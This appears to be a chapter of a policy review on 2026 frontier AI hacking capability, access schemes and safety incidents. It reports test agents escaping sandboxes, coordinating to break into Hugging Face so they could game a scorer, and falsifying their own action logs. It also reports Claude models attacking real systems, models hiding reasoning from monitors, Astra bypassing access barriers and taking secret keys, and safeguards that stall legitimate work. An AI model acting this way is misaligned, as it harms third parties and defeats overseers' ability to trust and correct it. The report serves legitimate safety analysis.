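A company that decides who may use the best defensive tool has power over the whole cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access from the first day, while many of their smaller competitors did not. OpenAI also chooses who gets access under a similar scheme.

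Anthropic's defence is that it chose partners by how many people depended on their software. If Microsoft repairs Windows, everyone who uses Windows benefits. This is a better argument for giving early access to Microsoft than to a security vendor, which might use the model to improve a product it sells.

Independent researchers could not apply for the first of the new tiers until October, six months after the launch partners started. Anthropic also considers the laws of the country where an applicant works, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable security concerns, but a private company is making the decisions, together with one government in the most sensitive cases. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this work.

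### How access could leak

Each new partner helps to defend more software but also gives attackers another way in. If each organisation had a 1 percent chance each year of losing control of an account, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 40 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a scheme that seems safe with a few careful partners becomes harder to protect as it grows.

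Anthropic never gives its partners the model's weights, so someone who stole a partner's account might use the model for hours or days but could not keep it. Anthropic can close a stolen account, and its rules on passwords, user numbers and data retention should help it notice one.

A leak of the findings would be harder to reverse. In November Anthropic had roughly 30,000 findings that it had not reported to maintainers. Many will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, but an attacker who stole the list would have years of research to work through. Patches can also reveal flaws, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox in the Epoch AI experiment described earlier. Once a patch is published, attackers can therefore try to work out the flaw and exploit it before users install the patch.

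### How long the head start lasted

Also in April, AISI saw the same unusually large jump in hacking ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as in Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview still led on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new academic tests of how well models exploit flaws. Anthropic had helped develop both tests, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than AISI's. Together, the results suggest that defenders had the best model for at least several weeks, but that GPT-5.5 was close behind from the start.

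On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. The first signs came in August, four months after the Glasswing announcement, when Z.ai ended its two-week delay and published the weights of GLM-5.3. Attackers could now run a very capable model without any company watching, though GLM-5.3 may not have equalled Mythos Preview.

In the newest results, Anthropic lists 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 on a hacking test and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Each company used its own set of tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable and do not show who leads.

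A few months can be enough for an organisation such as Mozilla, which controls its own code and had engineers ready to repair it, but is far too short for many open-source projects. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by the SANS Institute and two other security organisations warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI could exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. When Anthropic opened its three tiers in October, experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the main bottleneck.

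## The Hugging Face incident: harm from models before release

Anthropic's access tiers limit what outsiders can do with Mythos, but they don't limit what a model does while its developer is training or testing it. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity.

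### Eight weeks from the first signs to disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the hacking test mentioned earlier, to find out how capable its models were and which safeguards they would need. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Instead, it relied on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

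The agents got around both barriers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, but agents running on the research model, which was of similar scale, did most of the damage. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

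| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
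| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI did not know the source either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

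The response to the June alert is harder to excuse than the failure of the sandbox. OpenAI reports that the staff on call correctly traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, yet let the test continue. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand the significance of the messages. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests on 27 June and found out why the agents were communicating, it would have had two weeks before the break-in.

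### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own tally also includes five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to test material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

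The harm was limited, partly because of where the agents went. Booth points out that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

### Cheating on a test

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they studied the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

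ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

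Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated. Such falsification weakens any safety plan that depends on people reading the records afterwards.

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue": "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He is right that the agents were trying to pass a test and had not turned against their makers. But some agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway, while a few others refused to take part. A model that will break into another company for a better score is dangerous even if it has no goal of its own.

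OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating. It also found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup made the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Its monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running during these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate after improving the monitors with hindsight, so they might do less well against a new kind of attack.

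### The training pause

On 18 August OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, while smaller runs tested the new protections. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

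OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If it raises a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test rather than a reason to continue it.

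Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than any fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guarantees they will, and that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. OpenAI chose the length of its own pause, and no outside body had to approve the new protections.

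### Anthropic finds similar cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. In each of these tests, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

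| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's systems | Continued, reasoning that it was in a simulation |
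| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

These incidents were less severe than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. The models also used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier. But neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in, and Anthropic might not have looked for these incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

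Anthropic at first described the three cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but withdrew that explanation after a longer study. It concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in the original case, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

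In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation, but the rates are too high to rely on the model alone for safety. One type of monitor also missed the original Mythos 5 attack because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

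These cases were rare, which helps explain why Anthropic overlooked them. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of runs after the fact. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 96 percent chance of missing all six.

Other organisations have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Meta has reported an escape from a test environment, and that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own hacking tests, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log every incident and investigate the most serious.

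### Why a check at release comes too late

Staged release is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when people outside the company get it. OpenAI did not plan to release its research model, so even a strict release review would not have covered it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents were also less restrained in the laboratory than the same model would have been in ChatGPT.

METR had warned of this gap in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Unlike an untested car that stays in the factory, an unreleased AI model can cause harm, because thieves can steal its weights, staff can misuse it, and the model itself can act on the company's networks. METR therefore wanted developers to test for danger during training and before internal use.

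Earlier testing has its own risks. To measure a model's full hacking ability, a company must remove the safeguards that would stop it from hacking and run it on difficult tasks many times. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents both happened during tests meant to make models safer. More testing is still worthwhile, but hacking tests now need the kind of containment that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

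Some of the trouble starts earlier, during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to escape its sandbox and attack other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. In February the company had undone three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, and in April it had found problems in more than 10 percent of its training exercises. A review just before launch might detect a habit of gaming rewards, but by then the company would have to retrain the model or try to suppress the behavior.

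Companies have added some checks since the summer. OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and monitors all use of Astra with tools. Anthropic, which had made its staff wait 24 hours for Mythos Preview, has since extended monitoring to most of its internal agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Outside testers who use its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking must keep the models off the internet by default, check that each task has a solution, and watch the runs as they happen.

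Most of these measures monitor models that staff are already using. They do not set a fixed standard that a model must meet before internal use, as there is before public release. The law does little to change this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state, but state officials do not approve a model before staff start using it.

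### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Her sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said some models concealed their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. Some thought the problem could be solved, and several feared executives would put profit first.

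OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that, to improve security, Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training a recent model.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, which is a lot for a story of this kind, but all were anonymous. Readers cannot tell how many of them worked on the models, or what share of the two companies' staff agrees with them. The claims about hidden reasoning are especially hard to assess without the test results. But both companies' published accounts of the summer support the general worry about control, and neither company denied it in its reply.

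### The case for keeping models inside

Internal-only use protects against misuse because a criminal without an account cannot ask the model for help. It also gives the company time to build safeguards, and the public can still benefit from some of the work. Mills describes a compromise in which companies would offer products for business or science without giving customers open access to the underlying model.

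But keeping a model private protects only against outsiders, so it did not protect Hugging Face from the research model. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, using it to write the company's code and run its experiments may be riskier than letting the public use a closely monitored version. It would make more sense to restrict internal use of such a model as well, or to stop training it until the company can control it.

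Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice problems. Users found the flattery in GPT-4o within a weekend, but nobody outside a company can test a model that only its staff can use. Invited reviewers can replace some of that scrutiny, but on terms the company sets. OpenAI chose the period METR could investigate, limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR's researchers acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about the draft.

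The terms of Anthropic's reviews have varied widely. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers much better access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because that evidence might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In a companion review of the company's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Anthropic has promised METR at least eight weeks and wide access to staff and records for METR's investigation of the four break-ins.

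Permanent internal use would also concentrate power. A company that keeps its best model can use it to speed up its own research, while customers, competitors and governments work with something weaker and may not know how far behind they are. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that a company could automate its research in private and gain enormous power before anyone could check it. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter told a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have done. If a model were secret, legislators would have to get most of that information from its owner.

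Keeping a model internal is therefore a reasonable temporary measure when the company can control the model but customers might misuse it. It does little to address the fears Mills reported, which are mostly about whether companies can control their models.

### Europe's dispute over the research exemption

The European Commission is considering whether the summer's break-ins violated the EU's AI Act. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

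Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached other companies' systems. The companies could answer that they had never meant to test there, and that their instructions to the models or the design of the sandbox reflected this.

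OpenAI's research model is the hardest case for the Commission because OpenAI never planned to put it on the market. If the lawyers' reading is correct, the Commission can restrict the sale of a model in Europe but has little power over one that a company uses only internally, even after that model has broken into another organization's systems.

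## GPT-6 Astra: from a pause to wide release in four weeks

The EU's AI Act may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. If a model reaches the framework's highest level, Critical, OpenAI has to protect it during development as well as at launch. OpenAI first applied that rule in August 2026, to GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. It began releasing Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

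### From suspicion to release

On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including Sol, no higher than High. The next day OpenAI announced the finding and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, while other work on the model continued. The rules required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of every agent running on Astra.

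| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Who could use Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work that broke the new rules | OpenAI staff, then invited outside testers |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back after the Hugging Face incident | No change |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient | No change |
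| 3 September | Published the system card and began a phased release | The first customers, with advanced hacking work reserved for a small group of testers |
| Following days | Widened the release | The general public, and businesses whose administrators switched the model on |
| Afterwards | Extended access for defensive work through its Daybreak Blue programme | Approved defenders |

On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Most of the detailed results came out on launch day. Several outside organisations had tested the model privately, but other experts had almost no time to question the evidence before customers got access.

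### How Astra met the Critical threshold

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra defences. For example, a browser may confine each web page so that a malicious one can't reach the rest of the computer.

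OpenAI began with standard tests, including ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high because Astra had probably read about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. In this test, Astra took control of the software far more often than Sol did, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

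The best evidence came from trials on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the product's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' makers and did not name the products.

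Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also found a large improvement. On its test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's success rates as 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite. One of Astra's discoveries would have let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

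Irregular's results make the rating less obvious. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI reported complete attacks on one browser and one operating system in its own trials. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of its highest rating, but it gave the rating anyway and accepted the extra duties that came with it.

### The UK test

Stronger evidence for the second condition came three months after the release. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for Astra and its successor, which OpenAI had launched on 17 November. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In the institute's earlier simulations, staff had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. This time they did not. They followed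 many standard defensive practices and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Runs that broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
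| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which is enough to show that its success wasn't luck. If its true success rate on this network were below 76 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time.

Both models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its simulations before. The institute had spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the results bear mainly on the second condition, since the models devised a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general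 goal.

The AI Security Institute switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses in its abstract that the results therefore do not describe what a member of the public could do with either model. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and a real team might well notice an intruder during the 42 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed. A setup error also made the task easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The next version of the test will assess breaking in and moving around inside the network separately.

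Zero Energy is good evidence of what Astra can do, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards stop people from using that ability, which matters more for the release decision.

### The safeguards and their numbers

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack others, and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. The company trained the model to refuse more reliably and to stay within the limits set on its work. It added classifiers that look for misuse, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, and monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever a customer's agent uses tools. It also compared Astra's behaviour with Sol's.

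| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed hacking requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack off-limits systems in a simulation | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 |

The refusal rates come from prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. OpenAI generates such prompts with programs instructed to break its earlier models, so a poor score for Sol is partly a result of how such a test is made. Half the prompts in the system card's jailbreak tests came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes the improvement more convincing.

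Even so, a patient attacker could exploit the 8.5 percent of requests that Astra did not refuse. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 percent. For Sol it would be over 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure and may do better than this. But an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and account checks, which the system card's tests leave out.

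The simulation of off-limits systems was a trap modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been trying to cheat on in July, and placed a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol targeted that system in 56 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the tasks without cheating. OpenAI did not train Astra on traps like this, although Astra's training penalised cheating in general.

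A score of zero doesn't rule out the behavior. As with rare faults in a trial, no attempts in 300 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. The trap also tested only one kind of temptation. When Astra met an ordinary barrier in simulated office work, such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way around it in 19 percent of runs. Most of those cases had low stakes, but they show that Astra had not learned to respect every limit.

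The 54,218 tasks came from real work that OpenAI's employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to its last step, had both models produce that step again, and simulated the results of any tools they used. A monitor rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's internal messages.

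Astra got 53 percent fewer of these flags than Sol, too large a difference to put down to chance. Its 34 flags amount to about one per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, one employee would rarely see a flag, but a service handling a million such tasks a day would produce more than 600 daily. OpenAI warns against applying the rate directly to its customers, who give the model different work. Astra searched for passwords and keys more often than Sol, even though it misbehaved less overall.

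OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so part of the drop in flags may be due to problems being harder to spot rather than to better behaviour.

### What a model does when it suspects a test

Another weakness of these tests is that Astra often suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility in 9.6 percent of the Codex simulations, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags. That is partly reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

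Apollo Research faced a stronger version of the same problem. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo, which had only three days with the model, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

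On 9 September, six days after the first release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that a lack of failures in its tests does not mean the model is reliable elsewhere. It also removed a chart comparing how often the models reason about being graded or watched, because it had caused confusion.

The most worrying outside result came from another pre-release test by the UK institute. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not harm anyone. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to the exercise. It invented identities, made useful contributions to win the developers' trust, and then submitted malicious code.

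According to the system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher figure, perhaps because it counts a different set of runs. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5, although it had behaved far better than Sol in OpenAI's trap.

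Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but they don't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's trap also relied on an unstated limit. A model can pass one test of restraint and fail a similar one. The institute had turned off Astra's hacking classifiers, which might have blocked some of the attacks. Astra also often wondered whether the environment was real, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only what it correctly recognises as fake. But Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems while reasoning that it was in a simulation, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers little protection.

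### Daybreak and the cost to ordinary users

OpenAI gave the public a restricted version of Astra and kept fuller use of its hacking skills for defenders. A small group of testers got this fuller access first, and others could get it later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's trusted access scheme for security work. Astra's top scores on hacking tests are for the model with Daybreak Blue access, so a security engineer with ordinary access might get refusals on tasks that Astra can do very well.

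OpenAI has kept this arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates Critical. Thesis9 reports that only approved security users can access a version that refuses fewer requests, and that OpenAI still monitors them. The company told *The Guardian* that it had tightened the safeguards on riskier help and added vetting for people who want broader access. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, whose hacking score Anthropic listed beside that of Mythos 5.2.

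The safeguards also affect people outside security. OpenAI warned before the launch that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious link to hacking. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may have to review an action before the model continues. When a company connects to Astra through its own software, the task stops instead, so an agent left updating a customer database overnight might have done only half the job by morning.

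OpenAI expected more of this friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to reduce it as it adjusted the safeguards. Starting strict makes sense for a Critical model, since OpenAI can loosen a filter later but cannot undo an attack. But it also means the protections may weaken after the launch, when fewer people are paying attention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also mentions a "significant compute cost" for checking customers' agents, which will give the company a lasting reason to cut back on monitoring.

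### Did the framework work?

OpenAI can make a good case that it did. The framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company, so staff had to stop work that lacked them. Anthropic had no comparable duty when it restricted Mythos Preview, because its policy set no threshold for hacking. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before staff can use them, and internal use is limited at first. These measures would have been useful before the July break-in, and they address the weakness of checking safety only at launch.

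The short delay is not a failure in itself, because the framework requires adequate safeguards but sets no minimum wait. Helen Toner had made a similar point in August when she welcomed OpenAI's slowdown in training. Four weeks might have been enough if the company had most of the protections ready or could build them quickly by moving staff from other projects. Much of the work had started earlier, with safeguards for Sol and the response to the Hugging Face incident.

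The less favourable reading is that OpenAI treated its highest risk level as a list of tasks to finish before a launch it was determined to make. The evidence for commercial pressure is circumstantial, but OpenAI moved quickly. It released two smaller GPT-6 models on 22 September, always-on agents powered by Astra a week later, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy for about 40 percent of its predecessor's cost. Anthropic, which faces similar competition, had waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing a model of that class to everyone.

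The framework also defines danger much more precisely than safety. It specifies the abilities that make a model Critical, but it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides when they do. *Path to Astra* reports the 91.5 percent refusal rate as an achievement but gives no rate that would have been too low. The launch-day system card included the institute's finding of 60 attacks in 499 runs, so OpenAI knew about the attacks when it released the model. It may have had good reasons, since the attacks nearly vanished under clearer instructions and customers' agents would have monitors. But without a standard written down in advance, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose its standard to fit Astra's results.

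The framework clearly caused the delay, and the new protections are real. But the framework gave no one outside OpenAI a say in when the delay should end. Four weeks also left outside testers little time. Apollo's three days were too few for a firm conclusion, and the UK institute could not finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra while it worked as an agent. Building Zero Energy took longer than the period between OpenAI's first public warning about Astra and the release of Astra's successor.

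## Proposals to slow the whole industry

On 12 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the whole industry, including his own company, to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had asked for less in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and thought more aggressive rules might be needed later.

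Amodei proposed pacing rather than a halt. He uses the term to mean that developers take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

He gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Code is a crude measure of progress, but METR also later estimated that AI had nearly doubled the company's pace.

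The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no worse behaved but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would put the danger between March and September 2027.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei still thinks this made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are different, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

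Events since July support his argument about research. Anthropic could rerun the Mythos 5 break-in with clearer warnings and watch what the model did, which was impossible with a chatbot that only wrote text. His argument is weaker for everything else that takes time. In 2023, governments could have trained inspectors and companies could have improved the security of their weights without a dangerous model to study.

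### One binding step out of three

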